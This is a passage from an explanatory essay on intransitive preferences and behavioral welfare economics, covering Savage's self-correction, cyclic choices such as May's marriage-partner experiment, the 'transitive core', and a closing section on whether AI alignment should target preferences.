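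People can revise inconsistent preferences themselves, as the statistician Leonard Savage did. Savage preferred a sure $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violate the independence axiom. He then asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he reversed his second preference and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but point out that Savage used a third preference to settle a conflict between two others. Different questions might have led him to a different answer.

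### Replies to the objection

*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that we can correct preferences without assuming an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Consistency can then be a standard for judging preferences even if no part of the mind is already consistent. This avoids the psychological objection, but several corrections may be equally consistent.

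The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Infante and colleagues also criticize, holds that sound reasoning can't produce intransitive preferences but may leave some options unranked. Infante and colleagues use the second point to argue against attempts to find a complete true ranking. Unranked options are less of a problem for the core, which can leave cake and fruit unranked if the data don't separate them.

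*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016) examines how economists infer people's objectives and welfare from choices that aren't always consistent. According to Sunstein's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020), Bernheim lists three premises behind judgements of welfare: people are the best judges of their own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern those judgements, and the same preferences guide choices. Sunstein thinks all three could be false.

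Bernheim had already argued in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009) that recovering hidden objectives from incoherent choices runs into serious conceptual difficulties. He and Rangel developed an alternative, the unambiguous choice relation, which relies on the choices themselves and requires no claim about an inner agent. Thoma (2021) argues in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* that this framework survives Sugden's criticism if economists rethink its moral basis.

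Sugden would rather judge policies by the opportunities they give people, without referring to preferences. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that this alternative has limitations of its own. Neither proposal can rank three options if the only evidence is a person's pairwise choices and those choices form a cycle.

Infante and colleagues do accept one use of methods like the transitive core. An adviser could fit a client's choices to a consistent model without claiming that the client had the preferences in the model all along. Similarly, a model of unemployment may give every job seeker one home address, although some people have two and others have none. Researchers must then assign these people an address somewhat arbitrarily, without claiming to have discovered where they really live. An adviser who uses the method this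 way couldn't justify overriding a client's choice by calling it a mistake.

### When a cycle may be reasonable

Some writers think a person can have cyclic preferences without making a mistake. Anand (1993), in *The Philosophy of Intransitive Preference*, argues that rationality doesn't necessarily require transitivity. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality requires it only in some cases. Fishburn, in *Nontransitive Preferences*, believes that the cyclic preferences of reasonable people sometimes reflect their true feelings.

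Fishburn cites a 1954 experiment in which May asked 62 students to compare three hypothetical marriage partners. The table shows how the partners ranked on each quality.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Highest | Lowest | Middle |
| Y | Middle | Highest | Lowest |
| Z | Lowest | Middle | Highest |

X is better than Y on two of the three qualities, Y is better than Z on two, and Z is better than X on two. Seventeen students preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. None had the opposite cycle, although coin tosses would have produced both cycles about equally often. May concluded that the 17 were choosing whoever was better on more qualities.

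*How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) makes this rule look more attractive by adding qualities. Suppose we compare two options on twelve equally important qualities and can't tell how large the differences are. If one option is better on eleven, choosing it seems obviously right. Yet with twelve options, even this rule can produce a cycle.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit also discuss an employer who cares more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ tests are imprecise, so treats gaps of up to three points as ties and chooses the more experienced candidate. A candidate with an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience beats a second with 117 and three years. The second beats a third with 120 and no experience, but the third beats the first on IQ. Bar-Hillel and Margalit compare such rules to rounding in arithmetic, which can be sensible when exact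 calculation takes too much effort. This defends the employer's method, but a more careful comparison may still reveal a true ranking.

Their example of three runners is harder to explain as an approximation. A beats B in 55% of races, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 65%. Someone offered a fixed prize for picking the winner should back A against B, B against C, and C against A, because any other choice would lower their chance of getting the prize.

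The money pump doesn't work on this person. If they have bet on A in a race against B, they won't pay to switch their bet to C, because C isn't running. They might pay to bet on C in a race against A instead, since that raises their chance of winning from 55% to 65%. But no other race offers a better chance, so they won't pay again.

We can remove the cycle by describing the bets more fully. "A against B" and "A against C" are different bets, and the bettor ranks all six possible bets consistently by their chance of winning. Gustafsson allows such distinctions when it is rational to care about them, as it clearly is here. Cases are harder when people disagree about whether the rejected option should matter, as with regret.

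Bar-Hillel and Margalit find the argument less convincing for food, because most people would rather have a delicious pie that isn't the best on the tray than a horrible one that is. Someone who instead always picked the pie more likely to be the tastier of two could have the same cycle as the bettor. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018) points out that some businesses do reward people for beating the alternative, so the bettor's situation isn't purely imaginary.

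A person whose preferences among three options form a cycle can still choose from all three. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, notes that pairwise preferences don't determine choices from larger menus. One solution is to average how strongly the person prefers each option to the others on the menu. The order of two options can then depend on what else is available, which Klimenko considers reasonable when people judge options relative to each other.

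The cause of a cycle determines whether it helps to override a choice. Moving an energy customer to the cheapest tariff saves them money, but making the bettor follow a fixed ranking of the runners would lower their chance of winning. Even the order B, C, A, which overrides only their weakest preference, would make them back B against A and win 45% of the time instead of 55%. For the 17 students, we have no outside standard like price or the chance of winning. If they still endorse all three preferences after seeing the cycle, any complete ranking would misrepresent their views.

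### The core without a true ranking

We can also use the transitive core without assuming that a true ranking exists. It is then just a list of judgements that none of the person's choices contradict.

On this reading, a strict ranking does not necessarily reveal a strict preference. The core ranks cake strictly above fruit for Joe because it keeps the judgement that cake is at least as good as fruit and drops the judgement that fruit is at least as good as cake. Joe's choices support both judgements, but only the second conflicts with what he chose when the biscuit was available. We can report that the first is uncontested without claiming that Joe secretly prefers cake.

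This reading also gives no reason to ignore the judgements that the core drops. The bettor stands by all three choices between runners, and if only A and C are racing, their preference for C is still the best guide. The core is more useful when someone has to decide for another person and wants to rely only on comparisons that the person's other choices don't call into question.

### Are preferences the right target for AI?

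Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI developers shouldn't treat preferences as basic. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and may be unable to weigh those values on a single scale. Their preferences can also change over time or conflict across contexts, in which case it is unclear what satisfying them would mean.

Preferences are also hard to separate from mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a person's behaviour can fit very different explanations, even if we favour simple ones. For example, someone who appears to pursue one set of goals might have the opposite goals and always act against them. The transitive core can't rule this out. By the inverse axiom, reversing every choice reverses the result, so if someone always chose the worse option, the core would return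 the reverse of their true ranking. We need some assumption about how people make mistakes, and the choices alone can't confirm it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their roles, such as the standards for a good assistant. The people affected by a system would negotiate these standards. Developers could still learn rewards from preferences for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value off against another.

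One reply is that people must also judge what makes a good assistant, and those judgements can form cycles. Suppose reviewers compare three answers in pairs, choosing whichever is better on two of three criteria, honesty, helpfulness and caution. They could produce the same cycle as May's students. People might avoid this by negotiating limits that don't require a ranking, such as a ban on deception. But several answers may fall within the limits, and developers would still need a way to choose among them.

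Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list partial rankings among the better ways to represent preferences, because they can leave options unranked when people can't weigh the values involved. Their criticism therefore counts more heavily against a single reward score than against the transitive core.
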